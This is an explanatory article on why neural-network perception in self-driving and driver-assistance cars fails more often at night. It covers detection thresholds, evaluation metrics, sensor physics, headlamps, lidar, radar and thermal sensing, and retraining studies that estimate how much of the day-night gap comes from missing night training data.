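# Why neural-network driving systems miss things at night, and how far training data explains it

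## How does a learned driving system see, and what counts as a failure?

Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems mostly use neural networks to find other road users, signs and obstacles. A neural network is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, which engineers set by training it on example data. Older software relied on hand-written rules instead. The network that identifies objects, signs, lanes and free space in sensor data is called the perception model. Perception models make more mistakes in the dark, partly because less light reaches the sensor and partly because their training data contained few night scenes.

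### From pixels to a braking decision

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Sensors collect raw data, and a localisation layer locates the car on a map. Perception detects and classifies the things around the car and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, planning chooses a path, and control turns it into steering, throttle and braking.

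Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) built a pedestrian detector from standard parts in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, and it illustrates the perception step. The detector takes in a frame of 1024 by 2048 pixels, or about two million points of colour. A "backbone" network converts the pixels into features, which are grids of numbers whose values depend on patterns in the image. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger shapes such as a pair of legs. Nobody specifies these patterns. The network learns whichever ones reduce its error on the training images, which is why the content of those images matters so much.

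Three small output layers then use the features to estimate each pedestrian's centre, height, and a small correction to the position. These estimates produce candidate boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. One person usually produces several overlapping boxes, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and discards its near-duplicates. Finally, the system drops every box that scores below a fixed threshold. Feifel and colleagues set theirs at 0.01, which suits an experiment that compares many thresholds. A car on the road needs a far higher threshold, or its planner would receive too many false boxes.

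*Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) contrasts two other kinds of detector, both of which output scored boxes. Two-stage detectors first propose regions and then classify them. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, do both in one pass, which makes them fast enough for a moving car.

A camera delivers many frames a second, and a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one object with a path and a speed. Trackers commonly wait for a few consistent detections before they report a new object, and they keep a lost object on their list for a few frames in case it reappears. The planner receives this list. In a strictly modular car it has no access to the image, so a pedestrian who is missing from the list has no influence on the path unless another sensor or the free-space estimate detects something there. Other errors also carry over from one stage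 to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and potentially to a collision.

### Systems trained end to end

Many newer systems replace the chain with one network that turns raw sensor data into steering and acceleration. Training adjusts the whole network together, so an error in the final driving changes even the earliest layers. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) first worked this way in version 12, released in 2024.

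"End to end" covers a range of designs. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) distinguishes models that skip explicit perception from models that learn object detection or depth estimation as a side task, which makes them easier to interpret. One reason for using end-to-end designs is that a separate perception module may be tuned to detection scores that *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls "only weakly related to planning".

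An end-to-end system can still fail to perceive. It may produce no bounding box or confidence score to inspect, but it can respond to a pedestrian only if the pedestrian changes the numbers inside the network. If a dark coat produces the same pixel values as the hedge behind it, the network's output will be the same as for an empty verge. The output will also be wrong if the pixels differ but training never linked that kind of difference to braking. Nebot and Berrio Perez are generally optimistic about end-to-end driving, but they acknowledge this second problem. A model that learns by copying human drivers can struggle with rare cases because the relevant examples are sparse or absent. They describe further training on collected and simulated rare events as the remedy, but add that the fidelity of the simulation limits how far the gains carry over to real roads.

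Failures are easier to diagnose in a modular car, because its logs show whether the system drew a box around the pedestrian. With an end-to-end car that has no detection side task, investigators can only work back from the wrong manoeuvre.

### Five kinds of failure

Scoring a detector requires ground truth, the reference record of what was in the scene. This is usually a set of boxes that people have drawn by hand. A miss is a ground-truth object for which the model produces no matching box above the threshold.

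A late detection is a correct box that comes too late to be useful. Feifel and colleagues use a simplified braking formula to calculate the distance at which a detection becomes too late. At 30 km/h, with 0.4 seconds of processing time and a slippery road (a friction coefficient of 0.3), the car needs about 12 metres to brake and travels another 4 during processing. Fixed allowances for the front of the car and a safety margin add 6 metres, for a total of 22. At 60 km/h, the formula gives about 61 metres. A pedestrian whom the model first detects at 40 metres is therefore detected in time at 30 km/h but too late at 60 km/h.

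In a wrong-class failure, the box is in the right place but has the wrong label. A system can detect that something is there at one distance and recognise what it is at another. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked Tesla separately for the maximum detection distance and the maximum classification distance in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter about crashes in poor visibility.

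False alarms are boxes with no matching object, and some are more harmful than others. If a box around a real pedestrian is the wrong size or slightly to the side, the car still responds to roughly the right place. Feifel and colleagues use the term "ghost detections" only for boxes unrelated to any pedestrian, and consider these the most disruptive. That seems right, because a car with traffic behind it may brake hard for one.

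The last failure only shows up over time. Suppose a cyclist's confidence scores in four successive frames are 0.52, 0.47, 0.55 and 0.44, and the detection threshold is 0.50. The detection flickers, with the cyclist present in the first and third frames and missing from the second and fourth. A tracker can bridge short gaps so that the planner still receives a continuous track. If the gaps grow longer, the tracker drops the cyclist and starts a new track at the next detection, losing its estimate of speed and direction each time.

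### What a threshold does at night

The invented scores below are for one street, by day and by night. The detector looks for cars and pedestrians, and it partly confuses the things in the last two rows with pedestrians.

| In the scene | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| Parked car | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Pedestrian in a dark coat | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Reflection on wet asphalt | 0.04 | 0.41 |
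| Litter bin | 0.20 | 0.32 |

With a threshold of 0.50, the system finds the car and the pedestrian by day and raises no false alarm. At night it finds the car but misses the pedestrian. The network produced a box in the right place, but the box scored 0.35, so the threshold removed it.

Lowering the threshold to 0.30 recovers the pedestrian but adds two false alarms, the reflection and the bin. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), which introduced a large collection of labelled street images, describes the general trade-off: a lower threshold admits more detections, both true and false, and may reduce the number of misses. Here, a threshold of 0.40 is worse than both 0.30 and the original setting, because it admits the reflection and still misses the pedestrian. The reflection scores higher than the pedestrian, so any threshold that admits the pedestrian also admits the reflection. Changing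 that order requires a better model or a better signal.

### How testers score a detector

Testers first need a rule for when a box matches an object. They usually use intersection over union, which is the area the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover together. The minimum value for a match is commonly 0.5 or just above it. Two boxes of equal size score 0.5 when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, so the rule is fairly forgiving.

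Recall is the share of real objects that the model finds, and the miss rate is the share it misses. If a test set contains 200 pedestrians and the model finds 170, recall is 85% and the miss rate is 15%. Neither figure means much without the number of false alarms, because a model could reach 100% recall by putting boxes everywhere.

The log-average miss rate deals with this by measuring the miss rate at several levels of false alarms. In the definition that *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* uses, testers vary the threshold to reach nine levels, from 0.01 false alarms per image up to 1, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. They then take the geometric mean of the nine miss rates:

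LAMR = exp( (1/9) × Σ ln(miss rate at each level) )

A lower score is better. If there were only two levels, with miss rates of 40% and 10%, the geometric mean would be 20%, whereas an ordinary average would be 25%. The number of levels varies between sources. The survey *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020) describes eleven, so figures from different papers are not always strictly comparable. With a camera that delivers ten frames a second, 0.01 false alarms per image amounts to 360 an hour before the tracker filters any out.

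The other common metric is mean average precision, or mAP@50, where higher is better. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are correct. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. Average precision summarises this trade-off across all thresholds in one number for one class of object. The mAP is the mean over all classes, and the "50" refers to the required overlap of one half.

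Both metrics leave out things that matter for safety. Researchers usually compare pedestrian detectors on a "reasonable" subset of the test images, which excludes people who are too small in the image or too heavily hidden. Feifel and colleagues show that this rule can also exclude someone standing directly in front of the car. One of the best detectors in their comparison has a log-average miss rate of 8.7% on the reasonable subset and 32.6% on heavily hidden pedestrians. Both metrics also score each frame by itself, so late detections and flickering tracks barely affect the scores.

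### Training data and the conditions they cover

The training distribution is the mix of scenes, light and objects in the data from which a model learned. Standard machine learning assumes that the model will later meet the same mix. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the correct answers do not. For example, a pedestrian at midnight is still a pedestrian, although the pixels look different. Xu defines this formally as a change between training and use in P(x), the distribution of inputs x, while P(y|x), the probability of each answer y given the input, stays the same. The effect can be large. In Xu's experiment, a detector trained only on daytime images reached an mAP@50 of 31.8% on night images, against 45.5% for one trained on equal numbers of day and night images.

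Covariate shift is the closest standard description of what happens when a model trained on daytime data is used at night, although real nights don't fit the definition perfectly. For example, there are fewer pedestrians at night, so the mix of correct answers changes as well as the inputs.

Coverage is how well the training or test data represent each condition the vehicle will meet. A dataset can contain plenty of night driving and road signs but hardly any unlit signs on rural roads at night. A rare condition, or a rare combination of ordinary ones, is an edge case if the system must still handle it.

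A driving system must handle the conditions in its operational design domain, which are the roads, hours, weather and light its makers designed it for. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) lists time of day among the possible restrictions. In March 2026, the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarised a draft UN regulation that requires manufacturers to describe the environmental conditions in which their system operates, including weather and lighting. The UN adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). A manufacturer can include night in the design domain, but that description alone does not show whether the training data cover the nights in question.

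### Who is watching the road

The consequences of a miss depend on whether a human has to catch it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering body's standard classification, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). According to NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must remain fully and continuously engaged, whereas a Level 4 system does all the driving within its design domain and needs nobody ready to take over.

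Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. If the perception model misses a pedestrian, the driver is supposed to notice and brake, and under SAE's definitions a driver who stops watching is still the driver. This safeguard may be less reliable at night, because the driver also sees less in the dark and may not realise that the system is performing poorly. NHTSA told Tesla in a letter that the circumstances of nine crashes indicated that drivers may have been unaware that conditions had impaired the system.

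In driverless operation, at Levels 4 and 5, no human is there to catch what the perception model misses. Another sensor or a later frame has to detect the object, or the planner must already be driving cautiously enough to avoid it. At Level 3, the human may stop driving but must take back control when the system requests it, and an object that the system has missed will not trigger that request.

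When either kind of vehicle misses a pedestrian at night, the first question is whether the information was absent from the sensor data or present in a form unfamiliar to the model. The rest of the subject depends on this distinction. In the invented example, either cause could explain why the score fell from 0.70 to 0.35. The coat may have reflected so little light that its pixels hardly differed from the background, in which case more training images would not help much, but better headlights or another kind of sensor might. Or the pixels may have contained a faint, oddly lit outline of a kind that was rare in the training data, in which case training on more night images could help the model detect it.

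## What does darkness take away from cameras and other sensors?

Whether a dark coat leaves any trace in an image depends first on how much light each pixel collects.

### Counting photons

Light reaches a camera as separate photons, and a pixel converts some of them into electrons, known as photoelectrons. The photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photoelectrons on average, the count varies from frame to frame by about √N, even when nothing in the scene changes. The sensor's electronics add an error of their own, the read noise σ. Together they give the signal-to-noise ratio:

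SNR = N / √(N + σ²)

With a read noise of 3 electrons, a daylit pixel that collects 10,000 photoelectrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 100, and a night-time pixel that collects 10 has a ratio of about 2.3. (These figures are illustrative, as are the other worked examples below.) Image quality drops faster as the scene gets darker. In good light, cutting the light to a quarter only halves the ratio, but once N falls below σ², which is 9 here, read noise dominates and the same cut reduces the ratio to closer to a quarter.

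Detection depends more on contrast than on brightness. Suppose an object is 20% brighter than its background, and each background pixel collects 10 photoelectrons. The object's pixels then collect 12. The difference of 2 is only about 0.46 times the noise in one pixel, too little to detect the object reliably from a single pixel. Averaging over a patch of 20 by 20 pixels cuts the noise by a factor of 20, which makes the difference about 9 times the noise. Large objects can therefore be detected in a dark image while small ones are lost in the noise. By day, with 10,000 photoelectrons per background pixel, the same 20% difference would be 20 times the noise in a single pixel.

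DXOMARK's *Report Sample automotive RGB standard* (2024), a sample report from a commercial test laboratory, defines a similar measure, the contrast signal-to-noise ratio, as the mean contrast between two regions divided by the standard deviation of that contrast.

Where headlamps are the only light, an object twice as far away is harder to detect for two reasons. The beam spreads over four times the area, so each pixel receives about a quarter of the light, and the object covers a quarter as many pixels. In the example above, N falls from 10 to 2.5 and the patch shrinks from 400 pixels to 100, which reduces the contrast from 9 times the noise to about 1.5 times.

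A neural network's early layers combine neighbouring pixels and can learn to do much the same as this explicit averaging of patches. Clean daytime images need little averaging, so a network trained mostly on them may not learn to do it. So although photon noise limits what any model could detect, a particular model may fall well short of that limit.

### Longer exposures and motion blur

A camera can collect more light by leaving its shutter open for longer, but motion then blurs the image. If a car turns at 20° a second while its camera exposes for 30 milliseconds, the view shifts by 0.6°. At 20 pixels per degree, that smears every point across 12 pixels. A person half a metre wide, 90 metres away, is only about 6 pixels wide in the same image, half the width of the blur.

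Cutting the exposure to 5 milliseconds reduces the blur to 2 pixels but lets in only a sixth of the light. A pixel that collected 10 photoelectrons now collects fewer than 2, and its signal-to-noise ratio falls from 2.3 to about 0.5. Turning up the gain brightens the picture but amplifies the noise along with the signal.

On a straight road the blur is milder and depends on where the object is. At 20 m/s, a pedestrian standing 3 metres to one side of the camera's path blurs by about half a pixel at 60 metres and by 5 pixels at 20 metres. Blur is therefore mostly a problem in bends and for things close to the side of the car, while noise is the main problem in the image of a distant pedestrian straight ahead.

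The same trade-off shaped *DarkDriving* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of images taken on a closed test field by day and again by night from almost exactly the same positions. The team reduced the camera's rate from 10 frames a second to 6 at night to allow longer exposures, and drove at roughly 9 miles an hour (14 km/h), partly to avoid motion blur. A car on a main road can't drive that slowly, so these night images are probably sharper than the ones it would record. A lower frame rate also means that a car travels farther between frames. At 30 m/s, it covers 5 metres between frames at 6 frames a second, compared with 3 metres at 10.

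Event cameras avoid some of this. Each pixel signals changes in brightness as they happen, rather than once per frame. According to the review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, these cameras have microsecond delays, a wide dynamic range and very little blur. But they still need light, and few production cars have them.

### Bright lamps in a dark scene

At night, an oncoming headlamp can be millions of times brighter than the verge beside it, and a camera has to record both. Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest levels a camera can usefully record at once. DXOMARK's *Automotive Report Sample* (2023) counts a level as usable if its contrast exceeds the noise. The laboratory's test chart spans at least 150 decibels, a brightness ratio of about 30 million to one.

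In a single exposure, a pixel that holds 10,000 electrons and has a read noise of 3 electrons can capture a brightness ratio of about 3,300 to one, or 70 decibels. Night scenes can exceed that range, so many car cameras take a long exposure for the shadows and a short one for the lamps, then merge them. If the long exposure is 100 times the short one, the range grows by 40 decibels. Anything that moves between the two exposures can leave a double edge in the merged picture. Saralajew, Ohnemus and colleagues (2021) instead kept short and long exposures as two separate streams, each at 18 frames a second, in *A Dataset for Provident Vehicle Detection at Night*.

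Short exposures can miss LED lamps, which often switch on and off faster than people can notice. If a lamp flashes 100 times a second and stays on for 1 millisecond each time, a 30-millisecond exposure spans three flashes and always records the lamp, but a 0.3-millisecond exposure misses it about seven times in eight. Image Engineering's *Automotive Camera Testing*, a page from a company that sells such tests, warns that LED headlamps, signs and signals can flicker or vanish in a camera feed. A traffic light that looks steady to a human driver may therefore be absent from most of the camera's short exposures.

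Glare from an oncoming headlamp makes objects elsewhere in the image harder to detect, because some of the light scatters inside the lens and lands on pixels that should be dark. If it adds 100 photoelectrons to each pixel around the faint object in the earlier example, the object still differs from its background by 2 photoelectrons, but the noise rises from 4.4 to nearly 11. The contrast in one pixel therefore drops from 0.46 of the noise to 0.18. Software can subtract the average amount of scattered light but not its random variation. The object would need to cover about six times as many pixels to stand out as well as before.

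People have the same difficulty. In *On-Road Measures of the Nighttime Conspicuity of Pedestrians*, 20 people drove around a closed circuit and indicated when they recognised that a pedestrian was present. With low beams and glare, they recognised only 5% of the pedestrians dressed in black.

Stray light can also help reveal oncoming cars. Saralajew and colleagues cite an earlier test in which drivers noticed these cars 1.7 seconds before a camera-based assistance system did, because drivers can see a car's glow on a guardrail or the road before the car itself comes into view. The camera can record that glow too, but standard detectors detect the vehicle or its lamps, so the delay here comes from what the system has learned to detect rather than from a lack of light.

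### Headlamp reach and stopping distance

Away from street lighting, how far ahead a car's cameras can see depends largely on its headlamps. Low beams cannot simply be made brighter. SAE's *Pedestrian Visibility* (2009) describes the beam pattern as a compromise between lighting the road and limiting glare for oncoming traffic. Road signs are easier to see than a coat or a scrap of tyre because they are retroreflective, meaning they return light towards its source.

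The US Federal Highway Administration measured the effect on human drivers. For FHWA's *Enhanced Night Visibility Series, Volume III* (2005), researchers tested 12 lighting and vision systems and nine kinds of object with 30 drivers on a closed road in clear weather. One car had a thermal camera, which forms an image from heat, and its headlamps were weaker than the standard halogen ones. The drivers first detected the objects at these average distances:

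| Object | Standard low beams | Thermal car, headlamps only | Thermal car, with thermal display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in white, crossing | 252 m | 237 m | 292 m |
| Pedestrian in black, crossing | 125 m | 99 m | 201 m |
| Child's bicycle | 141 m | 122 m | 108 m |
| Tyre tread | 73 m | 54 m | 52 m |

These distances matter relative to a car's stopping distance. At speed v, with a delay t before braking and a steady deceleration a, the stopping distance is v × t + v² / (2a). A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with half a second of delay and a deceleration of 6 m/s², covers 15 metres before it brakes and 75 metres while braking, for a total of 90 metres. The half second has to cover the camera's exposure, the network's processing, any wait for a second or third detection, and the response of the brakes.

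The tyre tread, a small dark object with no reflector, came into view 17 metres too late for the car to stop. On the same assumptions, a car that first detects an obstacle at 73 metres can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 96 km/h or slower. The pedestrian in black leaves a margin of 35 metres, which the car would cover in a little over a second.

Real margins are probably smaller. The drivers in the FHWA study travelled at only about 40 km/h, and the researchers note that the way they aimed the lamps probably lengthened the distances for the standard low beams. Detecting an object is also easier than recognising it. In *On-Road Measures of the Nighttime Conspicuity of Pedestrians*, older drivers with low beams had a mean recognition distance of zero for pedestrians in black, even without glare.

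These distances are for human eyes, so they do not apply directly to cameras. Müller, Waldner and Bertram (2025), in *Comparison of Different Adaptive Light Distributions for Automated Driving*, tested a neural network in a simulation of headlamps on a German street. A pedestrian dressed in black stood in the lane 25 metres ahead, with no street lighting. The detector, a standard version of YOLOv8 with no extra training, missed the pedestrian under low beams but found them under high beams with a confidence of 0.74. Across 26 slightly different car positions, the average confidence was 0.05 with low beams and 0.65 with high beams.

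The comparison is unusually clean because only the light changed between the two conditions. But it does not isolate the physical limit, because high beams both strengthen the signal and make the pedestrian look more like one in an ordinary well-lit photograph. Better training might have prevented some of the misses under low beams. Müller and colleagues caution that their results come from a single static scene. In related work, high beams sometimes failed to reveal a pedestrian on the pavement, outside the bright centre of the beam.

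Hoffmann, Lerch and colleagues (2026) ran a broader simulation in *Quantifying the Impact of Headlamp Light Distribution on Automotive Camera Perception*. They measured the beams of 16 production headlamps and calculated how much signal each would give a forward-facing camera. They used six object-recognition networks to determine the signal-to-noise ratio needed, then calculated what share of the safety-relevant area ahead reached it for three levels of surface reflectance and five driving speeds.

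The share ranged from 19% with the weakest headlamp to 53% with the strongest, which still left almost half of the area with too little light for the baseline camera. The choice of headlamp mattered about as much as a large change to the camera, because with a well-placed beam Hoffmann and colleagues could shrink the area of each pixel by 84% and still match the weakest headlamp's coverage. The correlation between the camera score and an established headlamp rating for human vision was 0.68, so a beam that suits drivers does not necessarily suit cameras.

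### What other sensors keep in the dark

Lidar, radar and thermal cameras do not need visible light from the scene. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return, which gives the distance and shape of whatever they hit. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review, rates lidar and radar as high for night performance and cameras as medium.

Lidar returns few points from distant objects. *Pedestrian Detection Techniques for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* gives a typical angular resolution of 0.1° to 0.4°. At 90 metres, a resolution of 0.1° puts about 34 points on an adult, enough for a rough outline, while 0.4° puts about two. Surfaces that reflect little laser light return even fewer points, and fog scatters the pulses. Lidar also measures shape and the strength of the reflection but not colour, so it can locate a traffic light but not determine whether it is red.

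Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and relative speed. Darkness has no effect on it, and rain and fog have little. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) puts the range of modern automotive units at up to 250 metres, well beyond the reach of low beams. However, radar's resolution is coarse, so it may register an object at 100 metres without distinguishing a person from a post. Stationary objects are particularly difficult because radar cannot use speed to separate a stopped car from the bridge or barrier behind it. Reflections that bounce off several surfaces can also produce ghost objects.

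Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm objects emit, at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres according to *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, so they need neither headlamps nor street lighting. In the FHWA table, drivers with the thermal display detected the pedestrian in black at twice the distance they managed with the same car's headlamps alone, but the display gave no gain for the tyre tread, which was presumably about as warm as the road. In a later FHWA study in rain, drivers detected a tyre tread at similar distances with thermal, near-infrared and halogen systems.

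Thermal images also contain little detail. One recent automotive module has about 330,000 pixels (640 by 512), while many visible-light cameras have several million. The printed face of a sign tends to have one temperature throughout, so its text may barely appear. People are harder to pick out when the road and walls around them are close to body temperature. Near-infrared cameras, by contrast, record reflected infrared light, often from a lamp on the car. They can pick up road signs, but bright lamps dazzle them much as they dazzle ordinary cameras.

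Thermal cameras are attractive because they tend to fail in different circumstances from the other sensors. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* makes this argument about the robotaxi company Zoox, which uses them alongside cameras, lidar and radar. If two sensors each miss 10% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 1% of the time. If they fail in the same scenes, the figure could be as high as 10%. The survey describes the failures as largely uncorrelated, but it bases this on how the sensors work, not on a measured rate.

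### Measured performance at night

*DepthVision* (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on real driving scenes. Its method turns lidar data into a synthetic image and combines it with the camera image. At night, this raised one model's accuracy on safety-critical objects from 53.3% to 66.7%. The advantage over the camera alone grew as the scenes became darker, as expected if lidar is replacing information that the camera has lost.

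The complication is that a camera can make a good lidar system worse. *T360Fusion* compared combinations of sensors on its own dataset, using average precision for three-dimensional boxes:

| Sensors | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 87.5 | 92.2 |
| Lidar and camera | 89.2 | 88.7 |
| Lidar and thermal | 87.2 | 91.5 |
| All three | 89.6 | 91.6 |

Adding the camera helped in snow but lowered the score by 3.5 points at night. Among other detectors tested on the same night data, all five that used lidar alone scored higher than all seven earlier ones that combined lidar with a camera. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason in *IAF-Net*. Many systems that merge sensors do not adjust for how reliable each sensor is in the current light, so noise from a dark image contaminates the combined result.

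Lidar's high scores also depend on range. *T360Fusion* reports that average precision with four lidars fell from 94.9 within 10 metres to 45.8 beyond 30 metres. A car travelling at 30 m/s needs to detect objects 90 metres away, so the overall score overstates how well lidar works on fast roads.

*DarkDriving* also tested detectors with and without radar on night scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. A camera-only detector reached an average precision of 0.134, and one that combined cameras with radar reached 0.435. The two are different networks, so the sensors may not account for the whole gap. Both had trained only on daytime data. Radar returns look much the same by day and by night, but the camera images were both darker and unfamiliar, and we can't separate these two effects using the score of 0.134.

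## How much worse are models at night, and how much of that is missing training data?

Retraining helps to separate the two effects. Researchers train a model on daytime images and score it by day, then score the same model at night. They then retrain it on real night images and score it again on the same night test set. If D is the error by day, N the error at night and R the error at night after retraining, then:

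day-night gap = N − D

recovered by retraining = N − R

remaining = R − D

The part of the gap that retraining closes is evidence of missing training coverage. The night test images stay the same, so if the retrained model finds more of the people in them, the pixels must contain some information about those people. The model can't improve its score just by reporting more boxes, because the log-average miss rate is measured at fixed numbers of false alarms.

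The rest of the gap may remain because the sensor didn't collect enough light, the night scenes are harder for other reasons, or the night training set is still too small.

### Pedestrians in European cities

George, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, report all three scores for EuroCity Persons, a dataset of 47,300 street images from 31 cities. They used a two-stage detector from Pedestron, a collection of pedestrian-detection software, and YOLO26x, a general-purpose one-stage detector. Both had trained on the dataset's daytime images. The team then fine-tuned each detector, which means continuing its training, on the dataset's 4,000 real night training images. The log-average miss rates, in percent, were:

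| Detector and subset | Day | Night, before retraining | Night, after retraining | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestron, all pedestrians | 14 | 20 | 14 | 6 of 6 |
| Pedestron, "Reasonable" | 4 | 11 | 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Pedestron, small | 10 | 17 | 11 | 6 of 7 |
| Pedestron, partly hidden | 24 | 31 | 22 | 9 of 7 |
| YOLO, all pedestrians | 15 | 19 | 16 | 3 of 4 |
| YOLO, "Reasonable" | 4 | 10 | 7 | 3 of 6 |
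| YOLO, small | 11 | 17 | 13 | 4 of 6 |
| YOLO, partly hidden | 22 | 36 | 28 | 8 of 14 |

Across all pedestrians, retraining recovered all of the performance Pedestron lost at night and three-quarters of what YOLO lost. These results alone would suggest that missing training data explains nearly all of the drop.

On the easier "Reasonable" subset, by contrast, Pedestron's miss rate nearly tripled at night, from 4% to 11%, and retraining only brought it down to 7%. YOLO also started at 4% and ended at 7%. Because two different detectors reached the same score, the remaining 3-point gap probably isn't specific to either design. It could come from the night images themselves or from the 4,000 training images that both detectors shared.

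After retraining, Pedestron missed 22% of partly hidden people at night, compared with the 24% it had missed by day. Darkness does not make a half-hidden person easier to see, so either the partly hidden people in the night test set were easier to detect or the extra training improved the model generally. Either would also lower the night miss rate for all pedestrians, which helps to explain why it returned to 14%. The recovery therefore does not rule out that darkness removed useful information.

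### Why the split is only approximate

The day and night test sets contain different scenes, even when they come from the same route. Rößle, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DrivIng*, recorded an 18-kilometre route in Germany by day, at dusk and at night. They labelled an average of 20.6 objects per frame by day, 15.0 at dusk and 12.8 at night. Fewer people are hidden behind others on emptier streets, which could make a night test easier and hide part of the drop in performance caused by darkness. But the people who are out at night may be standing where they are harder to detect, such as on unlit kerbs. The daytime score is therefore only a rough guide to how well a detector could do at night if darkness did not affect it.

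George and colleagues report these scores as whole percentages, and rounding matters too when the differences are this small. On the "Reasonable" subset, Pedestron recovered 4 of 7 points, or 57%, but the unrounded share could be anywhere from 43% to 71%. For YOLO on all pedestrians, it could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. The paper also gives only one score for each setting, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

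Fine-tuning also gives a detector more training as well as different training. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed to fine-tune a second copy of each detector for just as long on extra daytime images, but they did not report doing this. They also did not score the retrained detectors by day, so a detector that improved at night may have become worse in daylight.

Xu's experiment on BDD100K, a large collection of American driving images, deals with the first of these problems. Every training set contained 40,000 images, and night images replaced daytime ones, so only the mix changed. The scores are for night images alone:

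| Night images in training | Daytime images in training | mAP@50 at night |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 31.8% |
| 5,000 | 35,000 | 41.9% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 43.4% |
| 15,000 | 25,000 | 44.1% |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 45.5% |

Training on an even mix of day and night images gained 13.7 points over training on daytime images alone, and the first 5,000 night images accounted for 10.1 of those points. The total number of images stayed the same, so the gain came from what the images showed. This is the clearest evidence here that missing night data causes a large loss in performance.

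In Xu's experiment, going from 5,000 to 10,000 night images added 1.5 points, and going from 10,000 to 20,000 added 2.1, even though the training set lost daytime images at the same time. Xu describes the later gains as diminishing returns, which is true per image but not per doubling. Xu used a single random seed, so differences of this size could be partly chance. Still, a detector trained on a few thousand night images would probably improve with more, and some of the gap that remains after retraining in the EuroCity Persons study may also be due to missing data.

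Xu gives no daytime score for any of these models, so the experiment shows how much night images help, but not how much of a day-night gap they close.

### Daytime scenes made to look like night

George and colleagues also tried day-to-night translation, which generates a night version of a daytime image so that the daytime labels can be reused. They adapted an image generator using real night photographs, and penalised it during training whenever a separate detector could no longer find the pedestrians in their original positions. They then used it to translate 4,266 labelled daytime images. Without the penalty, a YOLO detector fine-tuned on the translated images missed 19.8% of pedestrians at night, slightly more than one with no night training.

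With that step included, the miss rates for all pedestrians in real night images were:

| Fine-tuning data | Pedestron | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| None (daytime training only) | 20% | 19% |
| Translated images only | 16% | 18% |
| Translated, plus about 213 real night images | 15% | 17% |
| Translated, plus about 427 real night images | 15% | not reported |
| Translated, plus about 853 real night images | 14% | not reported |
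| 4,000 real night images | 14% | 16% |

The numbers of real images equal 5%, 10% and 20% of the number of translated images. George and colleagues say that YOLO improved little or not at all beyond 5%.

The translated images showed daytime streets, traffic and people, recorded in good light, with only their appearance changed to look like night. Yet these images alone recovered 4 of the 6 points that Pedestron had lost. This suggests that much of its difficulty came from unfamiliar brightness, colour and lamps rather than from anything people or traffic do only at night, which fits the idea of covariate shift.

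Comparing the images themselves supports the same conclusion. The team used an existing detector's features to calculate the distance between sets of images. The daytime and night sets were 34.8 apart, while two separate sets of real night images were 5.6 apart. Translating the daytime images reduced their distance from the real night images to 11.3.

The case is weaker for YOLO, because the translated images recovered only 1 of the 3 points that real night images recovered. On the "Reasonable" subset, the translated images reduced Pedestron's miss rate from 11% to 9%, while real night images reduced it to 7%.

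The translated images gave the detectors thousands of new labelled scenes as well as a new appearance, because they came from the dataset's validation split, not its training split. Fine-tuning on the same images in their original daylight would have shown how much the extra scenes contributed, but George and colleagues report no such test. Two other translation methods used the same scenes and left Pedestron worse than before, at 21% and 37%, so new scenes don't help if the translation is poor.

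The evidence for the mixed sets has a similar gap. Pedestron reached 14% with translated images and about 853 real ones, but there is no score for the real images alone. Xu's results suggest that a modest number of real night images can help a great deal, so the real images may have contributed more than it appears from the mixed score.

### The same places by day and at night

Wang and colleagues collected matched day and night images of the same parked cars on a closed test field, which removes most of the difference in content. Their detector, YOLOv11, had already been trained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs, and it found cars in the night images with an average precision of 0.316. After they fine-tuned it on daytime images from the same test field, its average precision at night fell to 0.166.

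The extra training used daytime images of the same place and cars, and it nearly halved the detector's score at night. The COCO photographs vary much more in lighting and setting, and the daytime images probably narrowed what the detector had learned from them. A company that trains its detector on more daytime data from the roads it serves could therefore make it worse at night.

Wang and colleagues trained a second network to turn each night image into an approximation of its daytime partner. They gave the result to the detector they had fine-tuned on daytime images, without retraining it on night images. The score rose from 0.166 to 0.550. At first sight, this means that the night images already contained most of the necessary information.

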